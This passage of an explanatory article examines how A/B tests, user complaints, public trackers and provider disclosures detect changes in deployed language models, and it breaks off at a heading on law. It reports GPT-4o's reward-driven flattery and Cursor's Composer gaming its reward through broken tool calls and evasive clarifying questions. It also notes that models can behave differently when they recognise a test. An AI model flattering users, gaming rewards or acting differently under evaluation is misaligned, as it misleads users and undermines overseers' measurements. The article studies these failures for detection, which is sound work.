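The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. This points to a general weakness of A/B tests, which measure only the difference from the current version. If four updates in a row each raise the share of flattering answers by two percentage points, and users slightly prefer each new version, all four pass, although the share has risen by eight points. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version too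 would reveal the full increase.

### When the test measures what the training rewarded

OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so any fault that the reward had encouraged was likely to score well in the tests.

Suppose users approve of 80% of plain answers and 85% of flattering ones that are no more useful. An update that raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40% lifts approval from 80.5% to 82%. An A/B test with about 10,600 independent ratings per arm has an 80% chance of detecting this gain. More ratings would make the company more certain that approval had risen, but wouldn't show that flattery was the reason.

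Usage is also an ambiguous measure. People may return to a chatbot every day because it helps them or because they have become dependent on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding is a reason not to treat more use as proof of a better product.

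OpenAI initially said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant may regret it after losing money on the plan, and a rating given right after the answer can't record that regret. Delayed regret probably explains only part of the rejection, because the complaints began as soon as the update was out. The people who complained weren't a random sample of users, and OpenAI's two posts give no approval figures for the days after the release, so most users may still have preferred the new version. The company withdrew it because flattery broke its own rules for the model, which apply even if most users like being flattered.

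### Harm to a minority

Even if a company measures the right thing, the average can hide a serious loss for a few users, as it can in a benchmark. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the current version, and an update lowers satisfaction by 20 points among 3% of them without affecting anyone else. The overall rate falls by 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points, from 80% to 79.4%. By the formula for comparing two separate samples, detecting this with 80% power takes

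$$n=\frac{7.85\,(0.8\times0.2+0.794\times0.206)}{0.006^2}\approx 70{,}000$$

users per arm. Within the affected group, satisfaction falls from 80% to 60%, and about 80 users per arm are enough. A random sample of 2,600 users would contain that many.

The saving depends on knowing the group in advance. A company that checks 20 possible groups and limits the total risk of a false alarm to 5% needs about 150 members of the affected group per arm, or 5,000 users overall. That works only if one of the 20 groups matches the people who are harmed. Companies can easily sort users by country or subscription, but identifying people in a fragile state of mind is much harder.

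Gains for other users can reverse the result. If the remaining 97% become one point more satisfied, overall satisfaction rises by about 0.4 points, and a large enough test will show the update as an improvement.

A/B tests can't practically detect a drop in satisfaction among the smallest groups of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. An update that cut satisfaction by 20 points in a group of that size would lower the average by only 0.03 points, and detecting that change would take about 28 million users per arm. Some of these users might also approve of answers that harm them, and their ratings would then count in the update's favor.

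The alternative is to test the relevant situations directly. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses that fell short of the desired behavior became 65% to 80% less common.

### Novelty and overlapping experiments

People may use a new version more just because it is new. Suppose novelty adds four points to satisfaction in the first week and this effect halves each week after that, while the update causes a lasting loss of one point. The test will show differences of +3, +1, 0 and −0.5 points over four weeks. These average about +0.9, so a company that pools the whole month will approve a harmful update. Plotting the difference by the time since each user first received the new version would reveal the decline.

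A/B tests can also make the opposite error, rejecting an update that users dislike at first but then get used to. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can provoke a backlash. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default that May, paid users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. This option helps people who rely on the old version, but comparing the two groups can't replace an A/B test, because the users who choose to stay probably differ from those who move.

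Companies often run several experiments at once and assign users to each independently. This is usually harmless because the other experiments affect both arms alike, but the results can mislead when two changes interact. For example, a longer memory and a warmer tone might each raise satisfaction by one point on their own but together lower it by two, because the model starts praising everything a user has ever told it. If the company tests each change on a random 10% of users, only 1% of users get both, so each test shows a gain of about 0.6 points. If the company then releases both changes to everyone, satisfaction falls by two points.

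OpenAI wrote that the changes in its April update had each looked beneficial individually. But it also ran an A/B test on the combined model, so a failure to test the changes together can't explain the mistake. To catch the problem, the test needed to include a measure of sycophancy.

Choosing the best of several candidates adds another bias. If five versions are equally good and each result has a standard error of half a point, the winner will appear about 0.6 points better than the average candidate by luck alone. Testing the winner again with new users would correct this bias, but if the measure favors flattery, the second test would too.

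### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results were good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

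For GPT-5, released that August, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds live measurements to the offline improvement reported earlier. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users. This is a better use of an A/B test because it measures sycophancy directly instead of approval. However, it has a similar weakness. If the live measurement used the same kind of scoring as the training, the model may partly have learned to avoid answers that would be scored as sycophantic.

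Some problems still reached users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve response length, but automated monitoring detected more content flags. In March 2026, 13 days after announcing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases invite another message, so a test that rewards longer conversations could favor them, although OpenAI hasn't said how they arose.

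OpenAI also kept adjusting ChatGPT based on live results. In January 2026, it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened thinking time in the Extended setting, which people choose for harder questions, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it. Anthropic had to reverse a similar tradeoff in Claude Code that spring.

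Commercial pressure can work against the new rules. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The release notes list only updates that went out, so they don't show whether OpenAI has since blocked an update that won its A/B test. That would be the best evidence of how the process works.

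### What only a live test can show

A/B tests are still worth running after the April failure, but they should measure more. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety evaluations cover too little, don't represent real use, and are recognizable as tests. The last problem can change the result, because models sometimes notice when an environment is fake and behave differently in it, as Federico Cassano of the software company Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

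Live tests also include delays, unusual files and idle sessions, the last of which triggered Anthropic's caching bug. A benchmark might show that longer reasoning improves answers, but it can't show whether people will wait for them. GPT-5 launched with a router that sent harder questions to a reasoning model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI rolled the router back, and that a person familiar with the matter blamed it for a fall in daily users because reasoning could take minutes. OpenAI may also have wanted to save money. The fall in use shows a drawback that a test of correctness would have missed, though it doesn't prove that the answers were worse.

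OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* explains that the company now also replays past conversations before a release. The new model writes the next response to a real conversation, and OpenAI measures how often unwanted behavior occurs. The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time. OpenAI can use it to count flattering answers before any user receives them. Because replay doesn't capture users' reactions to the new responses, it works best alongside an A/B test.

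### Products that learn from users every few hours

Some companies shorten the cycle of training, testing and release to a few hours. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it on the suggestions that users accept or reject. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

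$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%.

The training method, policy gradient, needs data from the version it is about to change, so after each step Cursor has to give users the new version and collect their reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of opportunities to show a suggestion, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement was in showing fewer unwanted ones.

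In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. Before each release, it runs a fixed set of evaluations to check for significant regressions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Edit survival is a better measure than a thumbs-up because it reflects what the programmer decided after working with the code. But responses were also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

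Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

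Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. GPT-4o's update shows how much that condition matters. A programmer will notice a missing edit within minutes, but a person who enjoys flattery may never report it as a fault.

Rapid retraining also makes it hard to choose a baseline for a new version. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a two-week A/B test would span up to 67 versions. If each version is compared only with the one before it, the baseline moves with every checkpoint, and a slow decline is hard to detect. Suppose each checkpoint solves 0.05 percentage points fewer tasks than the last, which adds up to a loss of 1.7 points after a week, or about 34 checkpoints. If 4% of results flip between the two versions being compared, a paired test needs more than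 a million tasks to detect the loss from one checkpoint to the next. It needs only about 1,100 to detect the whole week's loss by comparing the newest checkpoint with one from a week earlier.

Cursor's fixed evaluations provide part of a stable baseline if Cursor compares scores over weeks as well as between neighboring checkpoints. A company can also keep a holdback group on an old checkpoint. That group must have the same harness as everyone else, or a change in the software will look like a change in the model. The company should also track simple measures, such as edits per request, because their meaning doesn't change when the company revises the reward.

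An outside tester may have only the product's name and a stored set of prompts and answers. A sensitive monitor could raise several alarms a day, all of which might be correct. Comparing the current answers with the original ones and applying a tolerance would be more useful. A benchmark that takes a day to run could run against five different checkpoints, so the tester needs to record the time of every request.

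## Are users right when they say a model has got worse?

Users are sometimes right. They complained about GPT-4o in April 2025, Claude in August 2025 and Claude Code in spring 2026, and each time the provider confirmed a fault. But people also complain about models that haven't changed, and a large study of blind votes suggests that they judge the same models more harshly over time.

### A changed model or a changed judge

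A user who complains is comparing an answer with what they expected, and either can change. If the provider has changed the model, the problem should affect that model or product, start at a particular time and show up in fixed tests. The model should also lose more often to unchanged rivals. If users' standards have risen, they should judge every model more harshly, including those with fixed weights, but their preference between two unchanged models should stay the same.

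Users' requests and the presentation can change too. In a Hacker News thread copied by frontpage, a developer of a consumer product suspects that users who repeat "the same task" are often working on a codebase that has grown for another month. According to Techzine, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team acknowledged that changes in presentation affect how users perceive performance.

Expectations alone can also produce praise. The same developer sometimes announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately wrote in to say the missing performance was back. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles an accidental placebo test.

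### Blind votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". They kept only pairs in which both models were dated snapshots or had fixed open weights. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

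They assume that a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches the voter's threshold *r*:

$$\text{both are bad}\iff \max(q_a,q_b)<r$$

Here q_a and q_b are the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it. Suppose two voters both rate the answers 6 and 7 out of 10. The one with a threshold of 5 chooses the better answer, while the one with a threshold of 8 rejects both but would still rank them in the same order.

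Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The preference between models was flat in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). In the 2023 data, that share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes. A flat preference is evidence against one model in a pair getting worse alone, but both could have got worse equally, so the argument depends on the models being unchanged.

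### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis in many ways to test other explanations. These are some of the results:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| With controls for the prompt's content, length and number of turns | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-turn English prompts only | 1.30 |
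| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to Arena's voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts are the most difficult alternative explanation to rule out, because the public log doesn't contain the text of the prompts. The features it records explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. If prompts could explain 10%, the unrecorded features would need to be about 2.7 times as important as the recorded ones to account for the whole rise. Prompts that the log marks as recurring often were the closest the researchers came to a fixed set. The rise among these was 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96, it could be due to chance.

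The way the models were served may also have changed. The researchers checked answer length for 40 models and found it stable in only eight. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month, while Claude 3 Opus's shrank by 3.2% a month. Different prompts or altered settings could explain this. Among the eight stable models, the rise was about two-thirds of the main estimate, so changes in serving might account for part of it but probably not all.

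The evidence about individual voters is limited because Arena identifies them by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and one person may appear under several addresses. The comparison of the same voter on the same pair also uses only 11,642 votes. However, voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, which fits the idea that people bring standards formed elsewhere. Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so the effect seems to build up slowly.

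The study can't show whether voters demanded more or noticed more flaws. It also covers only one website, whose visitors chose to compare models. Its data end in August 2024, so standards may no longer be rising by 1.71 points a month.

### Correcting for the shared drift

Almost all of these models appeared to get worse when viewed individually. Of the 18 models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month.

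For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Over five months, the correction turns an apparent decline of 7 points into about 1. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The subtraction removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that the voters changed. But a provider can use the subtraction without knowing the cause. If the share of answers that users reject rises by 3 percentage points for the current model and by 2.8 for a frozen reference that the same users judge blind, the current model probably hasn't changed much.

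Slowly rising standards can't explain a sudden burst of complaints, since 1.71 points a month is only about 0.4 points a week. But a burst can occur without a change in the model. On August 7, 2024, Arena's daily traffic rose by almost 30%, and "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by 8.7 points. The log doesn't show why, but the extra traffic may have brought in different voters.

### Complaints and outcomes

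| Complaint | Provider's first response | Confirmed cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT had become "lazy", late 2023 | Denial | None |
| Claude had become less capable, April and August 2024 | Denial | None |
| GPT-4o flattered users, April 2025 | Rollback within days | An update |
| Claude gave faulty answers, August–September 2025 | Confirmation of one fault | Three infrastructure bugs |
| Codex had become worse, autumn 2025 | No single large cause found | A bug that an outside developer reported in January 2026 explains some complaints |
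| Claude Code had become worse, spring 2026 | Partial denial | Three changes to the harness |

A commenter in the Hacker News thread recalled a theory that ChatGPT had become "lazy" because it inferred that the month was December and associated winter with shorter replies. The commenter gave no evidence for this.

The 2024 episode shows why a company's denial may not prove users wrong. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic's Alex Albert wrote that an investigation had found no widespread problems and that the company had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its inference pipeline. The Reddit user who complained had blamed the web app, where a new system prompt could have changed the answers even if Albert's statement was correct.

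A year later, users were right when they complained about Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic confirmed that an upgrade to its serving software had degraded some of the model's answers for 56.5 hours. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison considered the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

In April 2026, Axios mentioned habituation, in which people notice more flaws as their expectations rise, as a possible explanation for the complaints about Claude. A week later, Anthropic published its account of the three changes to Claude Code. Users may also have become more demanding, but that doesn't fully explain the complaints.

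The table can't show how often complaints are justified. It covers only episodes that attracted attention, and some episodes with no confirmed cause may have had one that nobody found.

### The Gemini reader poll

In late 2026, more than 1,200 readers of the technology site Android Authority voted on whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The Czech portal Volný reports that over 60% said it had, almost a fifth had noticed no decline, and 14.6% could not tell.

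The poll had enough votes, since a random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But these readers chose to take part, and dissatisfied users had more reason to do so. The poll also had no baseline. If standards rise over time, many people would say a model had got worse even if it had not changed. Asking the same readers about several assistants, including one known to be unchanged, would have been more informative.

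The result also doesn't show what got worse. Gemini can choose a model automatically based on how difficult the request is, and paying users who reach certain limits can continue on the less capable Flash-Lite. Two people with the same subscription may therefore be rating different models.

### What public trackers can detect

Public trackers run the same tests on a schedule, so users' expectations don't affect the results, but cost limits how much they can test. DailyBench cost about $200 before it ended. Several current trackers focus on coding assistants.

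Marginlab runs Claude Code every day on part of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming tasks. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* says that Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project. In early 2026, a commenter in the thread copied by frontpage pointed out that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. A co-author of SWE-bench, a related benchmark, objected that Marginlab seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

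If Claude Code solves half of 50 tasks, a single day's result has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a daily score can reveal only a very large decline. A month provides about 1,500 results. If these were independent, a 4-point fall between months would have a p-value of about 0.03, which is suggestive but not strong evidence for a tracker that people check every day. Marginlab always uses the latest Claude Code release and the newest model, so a drop could come from either the harness or the model.

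In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown plots each day's score with a 90% confidence interval. Two products over 95 days give 190 intervals, and about 19 of them would miss the true rate by chance, so a reader who looks for bad days will find some even if neither product has changed.

AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that tests models through their APIs. Every four hours, it runs seven coding tasks, each seven times, and it tests reasoning and tool use daily. It applies a Page-Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, to the daily results to detect a lasting decline, and sends two fixed prompts every hour to detect a sudden collapse. As of November 13, 2026, after at least 50 days of results on the current tests, the system had found no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5.

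This is modest evidence that the model was stable. Seven attempts at a task reduce random variation, but seven tasks cover very little of what programmers do. The model's combined score was 94 out of 100, which suggests that most of the tests were easy for it, so a decline on harder work might not appear. Testing through the API would also have missed the 2026 changes to Claude Code. The site tracks 26 models on three suites, which requires 78 detectors. If each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 days on average, the site would have one about every 13 days.

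Some trackers have simpler problems. *Did They Nerf Claude?* runs 50 difficult science questions twice a day through Claude Code on an ordinary subscription, and 21 results had to be deleted because runs hit the subscription's usage cap or the service partly failed. LLM Weather, according to its *About & Methodology*, compares each run only with the previous one and marks a model "down" if any correct answer becomes incorrect. If it used 20 questions and each had a 1% chance of becoming incorrect by accident, an unchanged model would be marked "down" in 18% of runs, or about once a day with six runs a day.

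In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) test 16 models on just over 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird or decoding a word. A full run costs about $50, so they test most models daily but the more expensive ones less often. From August 17 to 31, 2026, the scores changed enough from day to day to reorder the models, but no model steadily improved or declined. *GardenBench* suggests that models may improve and degrade after release, but with one attempt per task each day, ordinary noise could produce the same pattern.

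In the project's nine-day trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly from July 26 to 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing fits, but a slight dip in such a short trial is weak evidence that the tracker detected this change.

### The BridgeBench dispute

In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, claimed to have proved that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the hallucination test fell from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank from second to tenth.

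The computer scientist Paul Calcraft noticed that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabrication, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs. With six tasks, one wrong answer can lower accuracy by 16.7 points, which is more than the reported drop. The 24 added tasks may also have been harder. Nobody can tell whether Opus 4.6 had become worse at them, because the earlier run did not include them.

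Calcraft's objection invalidates the benchmark comparison behind BridgeMind's claim, but it doesn't apply to the separate complaints about Claude Code, which Anthropic later partly confirmed.

### What a burst of complaints is worth

A burst of complaints is useful evidence only if it is more likely after a real fault than at other times. Suppose a serious fault begins in 4% of weeks, and that a burst follows 70% of faults but also occurs in 5% of other weeks, perhaps because a post goes viral. The probability that a given burst reflects a fault is

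$$\frac{0.04\times0.70}{0.04\times0.70+0.96\times0.05}\approx 0.37$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider should investigate a burst even when it is more likely to be a false alarm. Now suppose many users independently report the same symptom starting on the same date. If this happens after half of all faults but in only 1% of other weeks, the probability of a fault rises to 68%. Users who repeat someone else's complaint add little evidence, because their reports are not independent.

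A user's report is most useful when someone else can repeat the test. It should include the exact prompt, the earlier and later answers, the time, the product and its version, and settings such as reasoning effort. A specific symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer or fewer files read before each edit, is better evidence than a feeling that the model is lazy. The user should also run the prompt several times, since one bad answer may be due to chance.

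Users who have saved old answers can correct for their own rising standards by sending the same 20 prompts again, asking someone to hide which answers are new, and choosing the better one in each pair. If they prefer the old answer in 15 of the 20 pairs, the p-value is about 0.04. The Arena results suggest that such side-by-side choices stay more consistent over time than judgments of whether an answer is good enough.

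## What do providers disclose, and can it be checked?

Saved answers can show a user that something changed, but the user usually needs the provider's records to find out what. Those records omit some changes that affect answers, and outsiders can check little of what they contain.

### What a fixed name covers

In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied in a comment that Willison quotes. Clinton said that thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could happen. Infrastructure bugs in 2025 showed that Claude's answers can get worse while the weights stay the same.

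Anthropic makes a narrower promise in *Model IDs and versioning*. It does not update the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but it may change the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. According to the page, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of any difference a developer notices on a stable ID. A stricter classifier can turn answers into refusals. If a shared filter caused the refusals of harmless protein design requests, Anthropic could tighten that filter for older models without breaking its promise.

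Older Anthropic documentation described snapshots with the same date as identical on all platforms. The weights may be identical, but the earlier search for border inputs on two Claude Sonnet 4.5 endpoints suggests that the serving can still differ.

Checking a model name for a date no longer reliably shows whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, undated Claude names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 have each referred to one fixed version, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated gpt-6-astra as that model's only snapshot. Google's documentation in late 2025 distinguished stable names, whose models usually don't change, from "latest" aliases, which Google moves to a new version after two weeks' notice by email.

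On September 25, 2026, OpenAI changed how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna behaved without changing their names. It fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised developers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI had released the models only three days earlier, so any baseline for image tasks recorded before the fix reflected the bug.

On November 3, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. A watermark changes the distribution of answers but not the weights. A sensitive monitor could therefore raise a correct alarm even though Anthropic had kept its promise about the weights. The entry gives no separate start date for the watermark, which makes it harder to match an alarm to the change.

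A model's behavior can also depend on which API is used to reach it. In the forum thread *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, a user reports that the same prompt to gpt-4o-mini always produced a bare rejection through one OpenAI API and detailed reasoning through another. This is a single report, but testers can easily avoid the problem by always using the same API.

### Retirement and redirection

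When a provider retires a model, it can either let requests for that model fail or redirect them to another model. A failed request stops the customer's software but makes the change obvious. A redirect keeps the software running with a model the customer did not choose.

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the March preview's dated name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to it. Google announced the change and told developers they didn't need to do anything. But developers who had chosen the March version could no longer get it under that name or compare it with the new one. Together AI's redirect of a Mistral model to one twice its size, described earlier, had the same effect.

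OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Microsoft (*Model retirements*) and DigitalOcean (*Model Support Policy*) give widely different periods of notice before retiring a model. DigitalOcean hosts open-weight models, among others.

| Provider | Minimum notice | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
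| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Azure (OpenAI models, 2025) | 60 days; 30 days before it upgrades a preview | Requests fail |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Requests fail |

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it. On October 14, 2026, it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice instead of six and did not state why.

Anthropic now gives less notice before it retires a model. An older version of its *Model Deprecations* policy promised at least six months. Users of Claude Opus 3 got about that long in 2025, but users of Opus 4.1 got 61 days in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. For now, a tester who wants to use an old version as a frozen reference has about two months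 after the announcement to collect its answers.

Newer APIs also remove controls that the cheapest monitors need. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, which makes logprob tracking impossible, and it accepts no custom temperature. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for all models in the API version of October 21, 2026, though earlier versions still accept it for some older models. Border inputs lose most of their sensitivity without a low temperature.

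### Changelogs

In the comment that Willison quotes, Ted Sanders said that OpenAI would give a changed API model a new name, with the explicit exception of chatgpt-4o-latest. A similar alias, chat-latest, now follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. The changelog gives the date of each update, so a drift alarm can be matched to an update, but no entry describes how the model's behavior changed.

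Anthropic's release notes describe features and prices in detail, but they list no change to the router or the safety classifiers between September 23 and November 9, 2026. A developer who suspects an infrastructure update can't tell whether Anthropic made no such changes or doesn't list them.

### Published prompts and the Grok incidents

After the complaints of 2024, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps, The Decoder reported. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats when web search is off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. A user who notices a change in a chat with web search on therefore can't rule out a prompt change as the cause. Updates to these system prompts don't affect the API.

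On January 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant and said it was meant to make the model's personality more conversational. Users can learn from such a note when to expect a difference, but they need the prompt's full text to look for side effects.

In February 2025, in one of three incidents that year involving Grok's prompt, users found that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval.

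On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a bad update, as Chauvin and colleagues note. The company said new code upstream of the bot had inserted outdated instructions for about 16 hours, and that the language model itself was not at fault. It quoted the instructions it held responsible and published the revised prompt.

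xAI was already publishing prompts by July, so publication alone did not prevent the third incident. A public file helps outsiders only if it matches what the software sends to the model, and they have no direct way to check that.

### Checking answers with the provider's help

Cooperation makes much stronger checks possible. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the random choice of tokens repeatable. The provider and the checker use the same seed to generate a random number g for every token in the vocabulary, drawn from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. The software then picks

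$$\text{token}=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}+g_i\right)$$

where z is the token's score and T the temperature. Over many seeds, this gives each token its usual probability, but any one seed determines the choice.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, T is 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model should pick the first token. If the provider's answer contains the second, that token's total is 0.4 too low. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.001 but hardly one of 0.4. Without the seed, a checker could conclude nothing from seeing the second token, because the model picks it 27% of the time. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, about 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly.

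The customer can also decide which answers to check after receiving them, so a provider can't pass by recognizing test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. But the customer should choose the seed, because a provider that could choose it might search for one that fits a substitute model's answer.

TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. The provider sends a compact code for the largest activations, and the checker runs the same model over the text and compares its activations with the code. For Llama 3.1 8B, the code takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full activations of the last layer. The method tolerates the small differences between graphics processors. But a provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the advertised model over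 the finished text to produce a valid code. A check like Token-DiFR's is therefore needed to show that the advertised model generated the text as well as processed it.

Both methods require a checker who has the weights. For a closed model, that would have to be an auditor or regulator whom the provider trusts. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to share the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them, and can then prove mathematically that an output came from those weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built a system called zkLLM that took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proofs were smaller than 200 kilobytes.

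| Method | What a successful check supports | Cost | What still requires trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The answer fits the reference weights, the prompt and the seed | Almost nothing for the provider; one run over the text for the checker | Whoever holds the reference weights |
| TOPLOC | The stated model processed this text | About 8 bytes per token, plus the checker's run | The same, and that the model chose the words |
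| zkLLM | The output came from the committed weights | Minutes of computing per proof | That the committed weights are the advertised ones |

The last gap in the table matters less for detecting silent updates. If the provider proves its answers against the same commitment in March and June, the weights have not changed, even if the checker can't tell which model they belong to. Each proof takes minutes, so this is practical only for occasional checks. None of the three methods would reveal a new system prompt unless the checker knows the full input. A provider that hides its prompt would have to disclose it to the checker or commit to it as well as to the weights.

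Model makers can also test the companies that host their open models. In 2025, Moonshot published a vendor verifier for Kimi K2 that sends the same requests to Moonshot's own API and to other hosts. It compares when the model calls a tool and whether each call has the required format. The test needs no help from the hosts and measures something developers care about. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, but others can repeat the test because Moonshot released it. When a host does poorly, the test can't show whether the cause is altered weights or a fault in the host's software.

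### Does any law require notice?

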